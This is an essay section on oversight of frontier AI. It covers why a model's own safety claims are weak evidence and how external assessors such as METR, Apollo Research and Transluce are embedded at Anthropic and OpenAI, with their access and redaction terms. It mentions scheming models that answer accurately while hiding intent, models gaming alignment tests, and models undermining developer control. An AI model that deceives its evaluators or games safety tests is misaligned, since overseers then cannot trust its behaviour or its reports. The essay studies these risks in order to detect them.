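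A model's claim that it is safe is almost worthless as evidence. Safe and deceptive models would both make that claim, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The model's accuracy in other subjects, such as chemistry, is also weak evidence of safety, because a scheming model could be just as accurate.

The people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment read the AI's answers, so the experiment did not test judges who only believe they know what the model would say. Recchia and colleagues recommend that researchers test whether oversight methods still work with such judges. An experimenter could tell some judges that a model usually gives one answer, tell others the opposite, and compare how they assess the same evidence.

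### Reasons for optimism

Much alignment research consists of tasks people can check. A reviewer can run an experiment's code or use Lean to check a proof. Current models also often reveal bad intentions in their chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem, or take obviously deceptive actions. These checks don't settle whether an honesty test measures honesty, but they can catch many other errors before anyone has to judge that.

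Other researchers can also replicate a finding. Rerunning the same code reveals only some kinds of mistakes. A replication that uses a different method and a different company's model is much more useful, because its errors are less likely to match those of the original.

Researchers can also measure how well evaluators judge difficult safety work before having to rely on their judgment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, or finished research projects too recent for the agent to have learned about. Non-experts would judge the agent's work with various kinds of help, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the known answers.

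Outside evaluators have no direct stake in a release, and their reviews have sometimes been unwelcome. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI speeding up AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its low estimate of the risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and question wording, among other problems.

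METR was less critical of the next report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both reviews show that an outside reviewer can get access to a company's private evidence and still publicly disagree with the company, though neither proves that METR was right.

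### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 both companies began to let outside assessors work on their premises. The safety research organisation Apollo Research had argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, but a model can cause harm inside a company long before then.

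According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), METR staff now have employee-like access and will publish the results of their risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

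A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
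|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access to internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

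Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it. Under further terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

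Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds more like contract work than an independent assessment.

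OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

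### What independence corrects

An assessor whose income does not depend on a release has less reason to hope that the model is safe. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Commercial assessors may be in a different position. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

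Unpaid assessors still depend on the company for access and may share its staff's assumptions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, quoting METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Social ties do not show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and its criticism of the February report is evidence that it does not simply defer to the company. But evaluators from the same community may make correlated mistakes even if none of them owns shares in the company.

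Assessors can also have the opposite expectation. Someone who joined a safety organisation because she thinks AI is dangerous may check a reassuring result more carefully than an alarming one, and being independent of the company does not correct that.

Redactions leave the public with less evidence to check than the assessors had. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, but readers have to trust its reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

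The ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models has a stronger effect. Transluce's public report will contain no bad news about those models whether they behave well or badly, so readers can't infer anything about the models from the lack of bad news.

Even with better access, assessors would not know how to measure the risk. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to find out whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to game the test. An honest assessor with no stake in the result can still make the mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

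A company could measure some of these weaknesses by giving assessors records from several models, one of them deliberately trained to misbehave, without saying which. If they identified that model only half the time, readers would know to give less weight to the assessors' reports of no problems.
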